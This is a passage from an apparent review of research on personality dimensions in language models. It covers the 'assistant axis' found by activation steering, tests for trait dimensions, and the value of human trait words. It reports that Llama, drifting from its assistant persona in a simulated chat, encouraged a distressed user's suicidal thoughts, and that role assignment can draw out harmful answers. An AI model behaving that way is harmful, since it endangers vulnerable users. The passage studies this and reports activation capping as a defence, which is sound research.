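Lu and colleagues derived dimensions from 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, played by three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). In each role, a model answered 240 questions, such as what it thought of people who take credit for others' work. It answered each question under five prompts, giving 1,200 replies per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the directions in which the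 averages vary most.

The main direction was almost the same in all three models, with ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along this direction correlated at more than 0.92 between models. The next directions were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective characters such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

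The models' default assistant was very close to the consultant end of the main direction but near the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "assistant axis" as the default assistant's average activation minus the average for all the roles. Steering a model slightly away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt a character completely and stop calling itself an AI. Steering it further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour and made it harder to get harmful answers by assigning the model a role.

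Keeping the activations within their normal range on this axis reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting the activations reduced this behaviour.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. The main direction ran from "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. In people, being calm mainly reflects low neuroticism and being methodical mainly reflects conscientiousness, but here they go together, much as the Big Five scores of models merge. Responsiveness, the broadest of Contreras's factors, similarly draws on eleven of his twelve kinds of behaviour. Three different methods have therefore found one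 broad dimension that resembles being a good assistant.

Post-training probably accounts for some of this, but not all. When the researchers ran replies from Gemma's chat version through its base version, the main directions were nearly identical in both versions. Fiction and other human writing may already separate sober professionals from ghosts and tricksters.

A model's position on the assistant axis is a state, since it can change from one message to the next. The corresponding trait, which could be called role stability, would be how hard it is for a conversation or a prompt to move the model along the axis. For example, two models might both begin as polite consultants, but only one might take on the role of an oracle after twenty messages about the nature of its mind.

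### Four tests for a trait dimension

A proposed dimension is useful as a trait of models only if it passes four tests. Models must differ on it. Each model's position must hold across situations, so that a model that is unusually cautious about medicines is also cautious about legal questions. Scores must predict how models behave in new tasks, and differences in scores must reflect more than differences in ability. None of these tests requires feeling, whereas the six characteristics that Zierahn and colleagues take from human psychology include an affective process.

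Ability can create the appearance of a trait. Suppose models that check their code carefully also check their translations carefully, with a correlation of 0.6, and both habits correlate at 0.7 with general ability. A standard formula estimates the correlation among models of equal ability:

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.11 / 0.51 = 0.22

Skill accounted for most of the apparent thoroughness. Few studies of model personality correct for skill, so many entries in the last column of the table are judgements.

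| Dimension | Models differ | Holds across situations | Predicts conduct | More than ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Yes | Little tested | Self-reports don't | Probably |
| Verbosity | Yes | Some evidence | Self-reports may, weakly | Probably |
| Responsiveness | Yes | Little tested | Self-reports don't | Doubtful, since adapting to a user takes skill |
| Boldness | Yes | Little tested | Self-reports don't | Unclear |
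| Deference | Unclear, since raters barely agree | Little tested | Self-reports don't | Probably |
| Role stability | Probably, but only three models tested | Little tested | Yes, when researchers steer a model | Probably |
| Neuroticism, as distress after rejection | Yes | Across several tasks, all involving rejection | Yes, some models give up | Probably |
| Extraversion | In questionnaires, perhaps through response bias | Little tested | Questionnaire scores barely do | Unclear |
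| Agreeableness, as giving way to users | Yes | Mixed | Questionnaire scores rarely do | Probably |
| Conscientiousness, as finishing work and keeping to rules | Yes | Often not; tools and prompts change it | Mixed | Hard to separate |
| Openness, as exploration | Yes | Varies from game to game | Little tested | Hard to separate |

Guardedness is the strongest of Contreras's five dimensions because raters agree on it most and researchers can count refusals. Like reliability, it can be defined by conduct alone. Its weakness is the lack of evidence that a model's guardedness is consistent across situations. A researcher could give 50 models harmless but suspicious-sounding requests about chemistry, law, software and health, and check whether the same models refuse most often in all four areas.

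The new dimensions aren't clearly better than the human ones. Distress after rejection, which is neuroticism reduced to one observable reaction, does about as well as any of them. It has an advantage over Contreras's factors because researchers measured it in models' behaviour. The quality of a candidate dimension seems to depend more on how researchers measure it than on whether its name was originally meant for people.

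### Reasons to keep the human terms

Human trait words are useful because people already understand them. When Völkel and colleagues asked 30 people to describe the assistants they had just used, 90% said "helpful" and 67% said "friendly". People know what a friendly chatbot is like without being told, but they need an explanation to interpret a guardedness score of 3.4.

Trait words also describe how a model comes across, which affects what people do with it. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), participants trusted agents prompted to be pessimistic slightly less than agents prompted to be optimistic. This effect doesn't depend on whether an agent feels gloomy. A hospital choosing a chatbot for frightened patients has good reason to check whether it seems warm and, separately, whether its advice is correct.

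Models have also learned how human trait words relate to each other. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) extracted the similarities between 435 trait adjectives from language models and found a structure much like the one in people's ratings of themselves and others. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* likewise recovered dimensions resembling the Big Five from the probabilities that models gave to such adjectives. A developer who writes "be more conscientious" in a prompt can therefore expect a model to connect the word with punctuality and tidiness without being told. However, *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* found neuroticism and openness only weakly and inconsistently.

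However, human cues don't always give the intended impression. For her dissertation, Voelkel, lead author of the voice-assistant study, built chatbots with three levels of agreeableness and three of extraversion, using speech habits associated with these traits in people. The cues worked for agreeableness but failed to make a chatbot seem introverted. One possible reason is that a chatbot answers every message immediately, however few words it uses, while an introverted person might not.
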